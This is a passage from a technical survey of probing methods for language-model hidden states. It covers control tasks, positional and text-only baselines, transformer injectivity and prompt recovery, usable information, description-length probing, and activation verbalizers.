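The conditional gain corresponds to $I(h;Q \mid T)$ in the split above, but it measures usable information, the reduction in uncertainty that a limited class of predictors can achieve. Processing a vector can increase its usable information about a property by putting the same facts into a form that is easier to read, although it can never increase the mutual information between the vector and the property. For example, the feed-forward step in layer 1 might compute from a token's identity that the token is a verb and store this in a form that suits a linear probe. The conditional gain would then be positive even though none of this information came from context.

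A researcher can check for this by shuffling the labels among examples that have the same probed token. Each token keeps its own mix of labels, but the labels no longer match the sentences. Training a new probe on the same layer with these shuffled labels shows how much that kind of probe can get from the token alone.

### Where the gains occur

Kunz and Kuhlmann also measured what each layer adds to the one before it. They replaced layer 0 in the conditional formula with the previous layer:

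$$g_i = \mathrm{Acc}([h_i;h_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{i-1}).$$

They then set negative gains to zero and divided each layer's gain by the total over all layers to get its share. They used seven versions of BERT, each trained on a different language. The probes had 64 hidden units, and the data came from 1,000 grammatically annotated sentences. They averaged the accuracies over ten training runs.

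| Part-of-speech task | Words with their most common tag | Words with another tag |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest baselined gain | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Layer with the highest conditional gain over layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Layer with the highest conditional gain over the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of the total gain from layers 1 to 3 | 75.7% | 76.5% |

These are averages over the seven models. Conditioning on layer 0 moves the peak to later layers, which fits the idea that the probed token itself becomes harder to read in higher layers and so lowers the simple difference. But most of the information arrives at a different layer from the one where a probe does best. About three quarters of the gain comes from the first three of BERT's twelve layers, and the middle layers mostly pass it on with small additions. The early layers' true share may be even higher, because the method counts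 positive gains and ignores negative ones, so random fluctuations in later layers also count as gains.

Kunz and Kuhlmann expected tags that depend on context to emerge later than the tags a word has most of the time. By the local measure, the opposite happened, and the largest gain for the uncommon tags usually came in layer 1. This makes sense if the neighbouring words are usually enough to determine the tag. For example, "judge" is hardly ever a verb after "the", and a single attention step can add information about "the" to the vector for "judge".

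The other two tasks concern grammatical structure. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", "lawyer" depends on "questioned", so its grammatical parent is one place to the right. The probe uses a word's vector to predict this distance in one task and the distance to the parent's own parent in the other. Accuracy peaked around layers 6 and 7 on average, but the largest gains came around layer 2 for both tasks. A researcher who looked only at the peak would conclude that BERT works out these relations in the middle of the network.

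The models behind these averages differ widely, though. Layer 1 provided 44% of the gain for common tags in the Finnish model and none of it in the German and Turkish ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the orderings are not robust and that this raises questions about the validity of probing in general. The early gains appear in most of the models, but the exact layer where they appear is unreliable.

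### Control tasks and memorized words

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe has found a general signal or memorized an answer for each word, which none of these baselines shows. The researcher gives each distinct word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by recognizing words and storing an answer for each. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe is right 97% of the time about parts of speech and 95% of the time about random labels, it could have reached the 97% by memorizing words.

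High selectivity makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the information came from context. A token's input embedding may contain a general code for "noun", which a linear probe can read at layer 0. Such a probe would be highly selective without using any context.

To test a claim about other tokens, researchers should assign the random labels to the words the probe is asked about. In Klafka and Ettinger's test of subject number, a researcher could randomly label each of the 100 nouns "A" or "B" and train a probe on the verb's vector to predict the subject's letter. If the probe predicted the letters almost as well as it predicted singular and plural, it could have determined the subject's number by recognizing the noun. The information about the noun would still have come from the verb's context.

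*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) argues that control tasks don't fit its experiment. The researchers studied why language models are bad at counting letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer to predict the count. The training and test data contained different words, so the probe couldn't have memorized the answers for the test words. They also point out that a token's identifier doesn't reveal its spelling and that a single linear layer has little capacity for memorization.

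The argument is strongest in one of their three settings, where the probe predicts how often a letter occurs within a single token. No token in the test data occurs in the training data, so the probe can't rely on memorized answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, these probes were right more than 90% of the time in the early layers. This is good evidence that the model's vectors contain information about spelling, but that information is about the probed token itself.

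In another setting, the probe predicts how many times a letter occurs in a whole word from the vector at the word's last token, and it was right more than 80% of the time. The training and test words differ but may share tokens. If the tokenizer splits off the ending "ness", the probe can learn from "kindness" that this ending contains two instances of "s" and apply this to "darkness". Datta and colleagues reply that the total depends on a combination of tokens that never occurs in both sets. The probe therefore can't look up the total for a test word's combination, but the last token can still supply part of the answer. Word length is another possible clue, since long words tend to contain more of any given letter. A classifier that received only the last token and the word's length would show how much of the probe's accuracy these two explain.

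The remaining setting probes the vector at the end of the prompt, for example at "is". Accuracy there was the lowest of the three, consistently below 80%. The final token is the same whatever the word, so $I(T;Q)$ is zero and everything the probe finds must have come from context. This setting therefore gives the clearest evidence that information has moved from one token to another.

### Controls for position

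A token's position can predict a probe's label even when the text at that position varies. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of chains of thought (the steps a model writes out before its answer). They took the vector at each token of a chain and inserted it into a second run, in which the prompt asked for an immediate answer to the same question. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

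Earlier positions in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by identifying a vector's position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to measure this. For the origin control, they gave all vectors at the same position one random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any connection between the labels and the particular questions.

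The study covered 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, and no probe was tested on a chain it had trained on. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the controls, the random or shuffled labels replace the real ones.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
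| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position control is more relevant here because it shows how much a probe gains from the positions' success rates. On average, the gain is small. The origin control shows only that the vectors reveal their position fairly well, which matters if position predicts the real label.

The averages hide some tasks where position matters much more, so a control for each task is more useful than one for the whole study. On multistep arithmetic, LLaMA's real probe scored 0.879, apparently one of the best results in the study, but the within-position control scored about 0.70. The success rates of the positions could therefore account for about half of the real probe's gain over guessing. At the low end of the scores, Qwen's probe for judgements about causes scored only 0.524, slightly less than the origin control.

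Neither control holds the token's identity fixed. If vectors at digits recover the answer more often than vectors at commas, a probe that recognized digits would beat both controls without finding anything about the state of the reasoning. Shuffling the labels among vectors at the same token, as described above for conditional probing, would test for this.

### Classifiers that receive only the text

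A text-only classifier extends the baseline from the probed token to the whole input. The researcher trains it on the same labels as the probe but gives it only the words, not the model's vectors. If it does as well as the probe, the words alone are enough to predict the label, and the probe's success gives no reason to think that the model has computed anything beyond them.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline on Pythia, a family of models with public copies from many stages of training. One task used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The probe predicted whether the subject was singular or plural from the final vector at the last token, here "cabinet". By training step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training, the probe on the largest model was almost always right. A probe on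 the prompt's tokens alone and a probe on random numbers both stayed near chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on all the main sets of test prompts.

He and colleagues also kept prompts with the same noun together when they divided the data, so the probe had to generalize to new nouns. Klafka and Ettinger probably did not do this, so the Pythia result is better evidence that a model encodes number in a general form and that this form reaches a later token.

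The same safeguard makes the text baseline easier to beat. A classifier that uses only token identities can't label "keys" as plural unless "keys" occurred in its training data. Its failure shows that nothing else in the prompts reveals the answer. It doesn't show that the task is hard for every text-only classifier, since one that checked for a final "s" would probably do well.

A text baseline is most informative when the property is abstract. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probed five language models for factors that affect human judgements of blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally and whether they should have foreseen the harm. In one scenario, a general orders a strike without knowing that there are workers in the building, while the platoon leader who picks the building does know. The probes used the vector from which the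 model predicts its verdict. For intention and for the duty to prevent harm, accuracy approached 90% in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing.

The text baseline was a classifier based on TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. Probes on only three of the five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) reportedly beat this baseline across most layers. Probes on the other two, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, did better than chance, but a count of the words in the scenario may be enough to explain that. Probes on all five models easily passed a test with shuffled labels, but this test is much weaker. It shows only that the vectors have some relation to the labels, which would be true even if they stored only the words of the scenario.

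Even for the three larger models, the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, so the vector could carry information from a sentence such as "the general didn't know about the workers", while the TF-IDF classifier used only the text of the scenario. A stricter baseline would also include the reasoning, since attention could reach all of it from the probed position. Second, many scenarios involve several people with different labels, and the scenario's text is the same for each of them. Because the classifier's input doesn't identify the person the question is about, it can't give different answers for the general and the platoon leader, which makes it easier to beat.

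A vector can carry information from context even if a probe on it fails to beat a text baseline. In these experiments, the scenario is context, so a vector that contained only a list of the scenario's words would still have taken in a great deal from other tokens. The text baseline tests whether the model has computed the property, whereas layer 0 and the frequency table test whether the information came from other tokens. Researchers who want to make both claims need both kinds of baseline.

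### Clues in the test data

Sometimes the clues to the label come from how the dataset was built. In edge probing, a widely used family of tests, a classifier receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as the grammatical relation between them. Critics noticed that classifiers often did nearly as well with vectors from a random network as with those from a trained language model, which suggested that the classifiers were learning the tasks on their own.

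Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of this to the data. They found that common edge-probing datasets have several biases, including some that reward memorization. Once they removed these biases, vectors from trained models did significantly better than random ones, even with simple probes. When a probe can get most test cases right from memorized pairs, better vectors can improve its score only slightly, so biased test data can hide real information as well as suggest information that isn't there.

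Kunz and Kuhlmann's divided test set partly addresses this problem, because it separates cases where a word's usual label is correct from cases where it is wrong. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent such clues. They varied the wording of their constructed scenarios, randomized names and genders, and tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data. They split the scenarios based on real Reddit stories at random, which gives less protection against recurring themes.

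### Sentences that differ only in the queried token

The most direct remedy is to use pairs of sentences that differ only in the queried token, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and "The lawyers questioned the judge". The probed token, "questioned", and its position are the same in both, so any difference between the two vectors at "questioned" must come from the change from "lawyer" to "lawyers".

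Matched pairs also make a probe's score easier to interpret. A probe that relied only on the probed token would give the same answer for both sentences in a pair and get one of them right. In the worked example, where the two tokens agree 90% of the time, such a probe scores 90% on natural text but 50% on matched pairs. A probe that relied only on position or on a third token would also score 50% on matched pairs. In a decoder-only model, every probe scores 50% when the queried token comes after the probed one, because the probed token's vector is the same in both sentences.

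A probe can still succeed by memorizing nouns unless the researcher keeps some of them out of its training data, as He and colleagues did. Matched pairs also test whether a token's vector depends on another token, rather than how the two are associated in ordinary text. Replacing "San" with "Los" before "Francisco" shows whether the vector for "Francisco" responds to the change, but the model was rarely trained on that combination, and its vectors may behave differently there than in normal sentences.

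The replacement should also have the same number of tokens as the original. If a model represents "lawyer" as one token but "lawyers" as two, "questioned" moves one place to the right in the plural sentence. A probe could then distinguish singular from plural by position alone.

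## If a vector already determines the whole prompt, what does a successful probe add?

Replacing "lawyer" with "lawyers" changes the vector at "questioned", which shows that the vector depends on the subject. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under stated conditions, any two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token in decoder-only models. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. It loses no information, because each output comes from only one input.

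The result applies to every position in a prompt. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "questioned" is the same as if the prompt had ended there, so it determines all three words of "The lawyer questioned" and their order. If the queried token comes before the probed one, we know without training a probe that the vector contains information about the queried token, so a successful probe has to be evidence of something else.

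### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

The proof treats all the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, as one point $\theta$ in a space with a dimension for each parameter. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, Nikolaou and colleagues look at the squared distance between the last-token vectors $r$:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The prompts collide when $D$ is zero. The operations in a typical decoder-only model are real-analytic, meaning a power series describes them exactly near any point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so $D$ is real-analytic too. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.

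To rule out "zero everywhere", the researchers need only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last vectors. If the last tokens differ, they switch off the layers, so the last vector is the token's embedding plus its position vector. If the prompts first differ at an earlier token, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token and copies it. The proof thus relies on attention's ability to carry an earlier token's identity to a later position.

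The parameter settings that give any one pair of prompts the same vector therefore have zero volume. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many pairs, so the collisions for all pairs together also have zero volume. Developers draw the initial parameters from continuous distributions, so the probability of starting with a collision is zero.

The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for these step sizes, this map is locally reversible except on another set with no volume, so it can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it into the collision set.

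An adversary can build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding is a more practical concern. Real parameters have finite precision and lie on a grid, where the argument about volume no longer holds (von Strauss, 2025, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*).

Rounding must cause some collisions between long prompts. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token in a prompt adds about 17 bits of possibilities. There are therefore more 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share one. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so collisions hardly affect ordinary text, but "lossless" is strictly true only of an idealized model without rounding.

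### How close the closest prompts come

For real models, then, the evidence has to come from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any layer they tested. The smallest distances for four of the models were:

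| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the same paper gives minima of 1.274 for Llama's last layer and about 1.14 for Mistral's, so the exact values are uncertain, but all are far above the threshold. The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were mostly pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

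The researchers also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and made new prompts by adding each token in the vocabulary to each of them. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B and again found no collisions.

In one of their smaller tests, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models should predict "dog" whatever came before. Yet the vectors at "lazy" all differed from one another, by at least 0.012 in Mistral's first layer and at least 3.494 in its last. That token, its position and the words just before it were the same in every prompt, so the differences must have come from the Wikipedia text.

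Von Strauss found that the distances grew similarly with depth in Llama-3 and Qwen models, but the vectors also got longer from layer to layer. The distances stayed roughly constant relative to the vectors' average length, so their growth doesn't necessarily mean that later layers separate prompts better.

Von Strauss also rounded the vectors after computing them. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, while rounding to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. A difference of 0.001 between two vectors is enough for injectivity, but a little noise could hide it. If the closest two vectors are a distance $m$ apart, they stay distinct as long as the error in each is smaller than $m/2$, but larger errors can make them coincide.

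Another of von Strauss's measures divides the distance between two vectors by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. This ratio shrank as prompts got longer, but it would shrink even if the distances stayed the same, because the comparison used random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position. The result therefore doesn't show that each token affects the vector less in a longer prompt. Measuring one token's effect would require changing only that token.

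Many of the differences between prompts may also matter little to the model's predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) identified the 128 directions in which a small change to the vector has the largest effect on the next-token prediction. Across ten decoder-only models, these directions preserved about as much of the distance between neighbouring prompts as 128 random directions would. The estimate for the larger models used only 200 examples, and the directions varied with the sample.

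### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own vector, one can in principle recover a prompt from its vector by trying every possible prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues also present a much faster algorithm, SipIt, but it needs the vectors at every position. For "The lawyer questioned", SipIt first tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the vector at the first position. After finding "The", it tries second tokens after "The" until one produces the second vector, and so on to the end.

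For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials. The algorithm uses gradients to try promising tokens first and usually needs far fewer. It recovered all 100 test prompts of this length exactly, in 28 seconds on average. With only the last vector, a search through all 20-token prompts would have about $10^{94}$ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Bell misreads SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from the last-token vector.

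SipIt finds each token from the vector at that token's own position, given all the earlier tokens. It never finds "lawyer" from the vector at "questioned". Its perfect score is therefore evidence that a vector identifies its own token once the earlier ones are known. The evidence that a vector also identifies earlier tokens comes from the theorem and the collision tests.

Recovery can fail even with vectors at all positions. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, started from an arbitrary embedding at each position and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's output came close to the known vector. They then tested the nearest real tokens. In GPT-2 Small, they exactly recovered 66.9% of 450 10-token prompts. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts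 on which they compared the methods.

Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens. The correct token was usually among the nearest candidates, so a wider search could find it. The lower success rate shows only that the first search was too narrow.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from the last token's vector alone. The decoder recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token texts and a smaller share of longer ones.

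### What happens to mutual information

Write $S$ for the text up to and including the probed token, $h$ for the vector there and $Z$ for any property. If $h$ determines $S$, then knowing the vector is as good as knowing the text:

$$I(Z;h) = I(Z;S).$$

If the text determines $Z$, as "The lawyer questioned" determines the number of the subject, the vector carries all the information about $Z$. If $Z$ is a property of a later word, the vector carries exactly as much information about $Z$ as the text so far does. In both cases the amount depends on the language and the property, not on the model, so it is the same in layer 1 and layer 32, however good the model is.

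In the earlier example, where two tokens agree 90% of the time, the probed token alone supplied 0.531 of one bit about the queried token. A probe with 95% accuracy showed that context added at least 0.183 bits. If the queried token comes before the probed one in a decoder-only model, the theorem shows that the vector carries the full bit, so context adds exactly 0.469 bits. A probe with 60% accuracy wouldn't lower that figure, and a perfect probe would only confirm it.

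Pimentel and colleagues reached this conclusion about probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which treats probes as a way to estimate mutual information. A contextual vector can't contain more information about a sentence's structure than the sentence does, and it contains exactly as much if the model is injective. The paper assumed injectivity, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for decoder-only models five years later. Pimentel and colleagues ran their experiments on BERT, which the proof doesn't cover because its attention runs in both directions.

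Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. By the same argument, when a probe succeeds at layer 10 and fails at layer 30, the presence of the information can't explain the success, since the information is present at both layers.

### One position and the whole sequence

A vector at layer 0 carries no information about the words around it, but after one or more layers of attention, the vector at the same position is supposed to determine all the preceding words. This may seem to conflict with the data processing inequality, a basic rule of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data.

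The rule applies to everything that goes into a computation. Write $H_\ell$ for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone, so

$$I(Z;H_{\ell+1}) \le I(Z;H_\ell).$$

But the vector at a single position in layer $\ell+1$ depends on the vectors at several positions in layer $\ell$, so its information can grow up to the total that those vectors held together. Suppose that half the sentences have the subject "lawyer" and half have "lawyers". At layer 0, the vector at the subject carries one bit about number and the vector at "questioned" carries none. After attention, both can carry the same bit. The whole sequence still holds only one bit about number, which attention has copied to a second position.

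In a decoder-only model, then, the mutual information between a vector and the preceding words should reach its maximum as soon as attention has made the vectors distinct. In the collision tests, that happened in the first layer. But in Llama-2-7b, for example, linear probes became worse at identifying preceding tokens in later layers. Probe accuracy must therefore depend on the form of the information as well as its presence.

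### Information that a given probe can use

In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave a formal definition of this difference in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest expected error that any member can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Z \mid h)\right].$$

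The usable information is the uncertainty about $Z$ without the vector minus the uncertainty with it, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$. If the set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, usable information can be much smaller than mutual information. For example, when messages are encrypted with a fixed key, the encrypted text determines the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the original from it.

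A layer can hide information from a linear probe without losing any. For example, suppose that a vector has two entries, each 0 or 1. The first records whether the subject is plural and the second whether the sentence is a question, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe gets one bit about whether the subject is plural from the first entry. The next layer replaces the first entry with a 1 if exactly one of the two entries is 1, and with a 0 otherwise. The subject is now plural exactly when the two entries differ.

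The new vector still determines the number, but no linear classifier can express "the entries differ". Its best strategy is to give both answers a probability of 50% every time, so the vector's usable information for a linear classifier is zero. A probe with one hidden layer can still recover the whole bit. The model's next feed-forward step can too, and a linear probe would succeed again after that step.

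Information about a token that seems "erased" can survive in the same way. The vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" still differs from the one in "Clone Wars", and another probe might be able to use that difference to identify "Star".

We can also divide a probe's error into what the vector lost and what the probe failed to use. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes a division of this kind for next-token prediction, where the reader of the vector is the model's own output layer. For a probe $q$, the expected error is

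$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Z \mid h)] = H(Z \mid S) + I(Z;S \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid h)\,\|\,q(Z \mid h)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who has read the text. The second is the information in the text that the vector lacks. The third, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probability distribution is from the correct one given the vector. Injectivity makes the second term zero, so any avoidable error comes from the probe, because its class is too limited, it had too few examples or its training failed.

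A probe's success on held-out sentences is still informative, because injectivity doesn't guarantee it. An unlimited decoder could recover the prompt from each vector and look up its label, but a probe trained on 4,000 sentences can't look up labels for new ones. It succeeds on them only if the model encodes the property similarly across sentences, or if one of the shortcuts discussed earlier reveals the label.

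### Counting the cost of learning the labels

A probe's accuracy after training doesn't show how hard the property was to learn. Probes on two layers may both reach 98% accuracy, one after 100 training examples and the other after 10,000. Voita and Titov proposed a measure that accounts for this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, while only the sender knows the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without help from a probe, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits,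 so good predictions make the message shorter. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue to the last label, $t_m = n$. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid h_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $z_j$ and $h_j$ are the label and vector of example $j$. Dividing the length without any probe by this total gives the compression, $n\log_2 K / L$.

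Here is an invented example with 1,600 labels for singular or plural:

| Labels sent | Training labels for the probe | Bits using layer A | Bits using layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | 60 | 160 |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 80 | 200 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | 370 | 630 |

The compression is 4.3 for layer A and 2.5 for layer B, because the probe on layer B needed many more examples to get down to 0.1 bits per label. Both probes are at that level by the last block, so a test at the end would show no difference between the layers.

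Voita and Titov also used a second version, in which the message includes the probe's own parameters, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. The two versions gave similar results. Both clearly separated real part-of-speech labels from a control task's random labels, even where probes reached similar accuracy on both sets of labels.

High compression doesn't show that information came from context. If the probed and queried tokens agree 90% of the time, someone who knows only the probed token needs 0.469 bits to encode each label. That alone gives a compression of about 2.1 on a long list. Researchers should therefore also calculate the code length with the layer-0 vector and compare the two code lengths. Compression also depends on the probe family and the number of examples, so values from different studies are rarely comparable.

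### Simple and powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Those who favour simple probes worry that a large network will learn the task itself, so its success will reveal little about the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks support this concern by showing that a flexible probe can also learn random labels. Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, because a probe can't create information and a better one gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information between the vectors and the labels.

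Both arguments are sound, but they concern different quantities. A stronger probe gives a better estimate of mutual information. For earlier tokens in a decoder-only model, that estimate has little value because the theorem already settles it. For later tokens, a strong probe estimates how well the text so far predicts the continuation, which is mostly a fact about the language. A strong probe is more useful for models such as BERT, where the theorem doesn't apply and the amount of information is an open question.

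A probe tests whether information is accessible to the kind of function the probe can compute. A linear probe is a reasonable choice because attention heads also compute their queries, keys and values with linear maps (after rescaling the vector). If a linear probe can recover the subject's number from the vector at "questioned", a later head could in principle read it in a similar way. If the probe fails, the model might still use the information, because the feed-forward steps aren't linear and could use information that a linear probe misses.

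Researchers can also avoid choosing a single probe. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues plotted accuracy against probe complexity and evaluated the whole curve. By this measure, static word vectors sometimes did better than BERT's contextual ones on simple tasks such as labelling parts of speech. The researchers took this as a sign that the tasks were too easy. BERT did much better than the static vectors when the probe had to work out a sentence's full grammatical structure.

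### Untrained networks as a baseline

The theorem also covers a decoder-only model with random parameters, before any training. Measured by mutual information, its vectors carry as much information about the prompt as a trained model's, so training doesn't add the ability to tell prompts apart. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found that even the relative distances between prompts didn't change systematically during training.

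Probes can also do well on untrained networks. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* reported that probes on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, labelled words with their grammatical categories strikingly well even when the LSTMs had random parameters. The advantage of trained networks grew when the probes had fewer training examples. The random networks preserved the identities of neighbouring words even better than trained ones did. A probe with enough examples could learn which combinations of words go with which label, so the network only had to pass the words along.

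An untrained transformer can also carry information about earlier words in a token's vector. Its queries and keys are usually small, so each head gives nearly equal weight to all the positions it can attend to. The head's output is then roughly the average of random vectors for the words so far. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe should be able to tell from the average whether "lawyers" occurred in a short text. This and the biases in the test data may help explain why random networks did so well in the edge-probing tests.

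Even tests stricter than probing can succeed on untrained transformers if the method is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) allowed arbitrarily complex mappings between a model's vectors and the steps of an algorithm. They could then perfectly match randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for a task the models couldn't perform.

To show that a model has learned to encode a property, researchers therefore need an untrained baseline. They train the same kind of probe on the same number of examples from the trained network and an untrained one, and the difference in accuracy or code length shows how much training has improved access to the property. But this baseline is too strict for testing whether information came from another token. Attention also mixes context into an untrained model's vectors, so a probe may do equally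 well on both networks even though everything it finds came from other tokens.

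## When a language model describes a vector in words, is it reporting the model or the text?

Some researchers now use a whole language model, called a verbalizer, as the probe. They insert a contextual vector into it, ask a question such as "Who did the questioning?" and read the answer. A verbalizer can answer questions about many properties without separate training for each, but it also has billions of parameters and extensive knowledge of its own. A correct answer may therefore reflect something the examined model computed, or the verbalizer may have recovered the input text from the vector and worked out the answer itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation.

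### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use one vector at a time. Suppose the text is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the question is about the country's currency. The researcher runs the examined model on the text and saves the vector that some layer outputs at the last token. The verbalizer, usually a second copy of the same model, receives the unfinished sentence "The official currency of x". At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one and lets the verbalizer continue the sentence. If the two models are the same, the method needs no training.

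Latent interpretation tuning first trains the verbalizer on a dataset called LatentQA, which pairs vectors from conversations with questions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their correct answers. The trained verbalizer then receives the vectors from one layer at all positions of a text and answers new questions about them.

A verbalizer is a far more powerful probe for cross-token information than a linear classifier. It can use what it has learned about grammar and the world to interpret a faint clue in a vector. It can also name New Zealand's currency even if the vector reveals only "New Zealand".

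Giving a verbalizer the vectors from all positions causes a further problem. If it receives all five vectors from "The lawyer questioned the judge", it can get the subject from the vector at "lawyer", so a correct answer doesn't show whether the vector at "questioned" also carries the subject. Some recent verbalizers receive even more input. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes vectors from every layer for up to 2,048 tokens.

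### Answering without the vectors

Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B on six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. In the main comparison, the verbalizer was based on the model under examination. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no vectors. They counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared in its first 20 tokens.

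In another control, they trained separate models to reconstruct the input text from vectors in layer 15, using 8.8 million text passages. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. These are the scores for Llama:

| Question | Original text only | Trained verbalizer | Text reconstructed from all vectors | Patchscopes | Text reconstructed from one vector |
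|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
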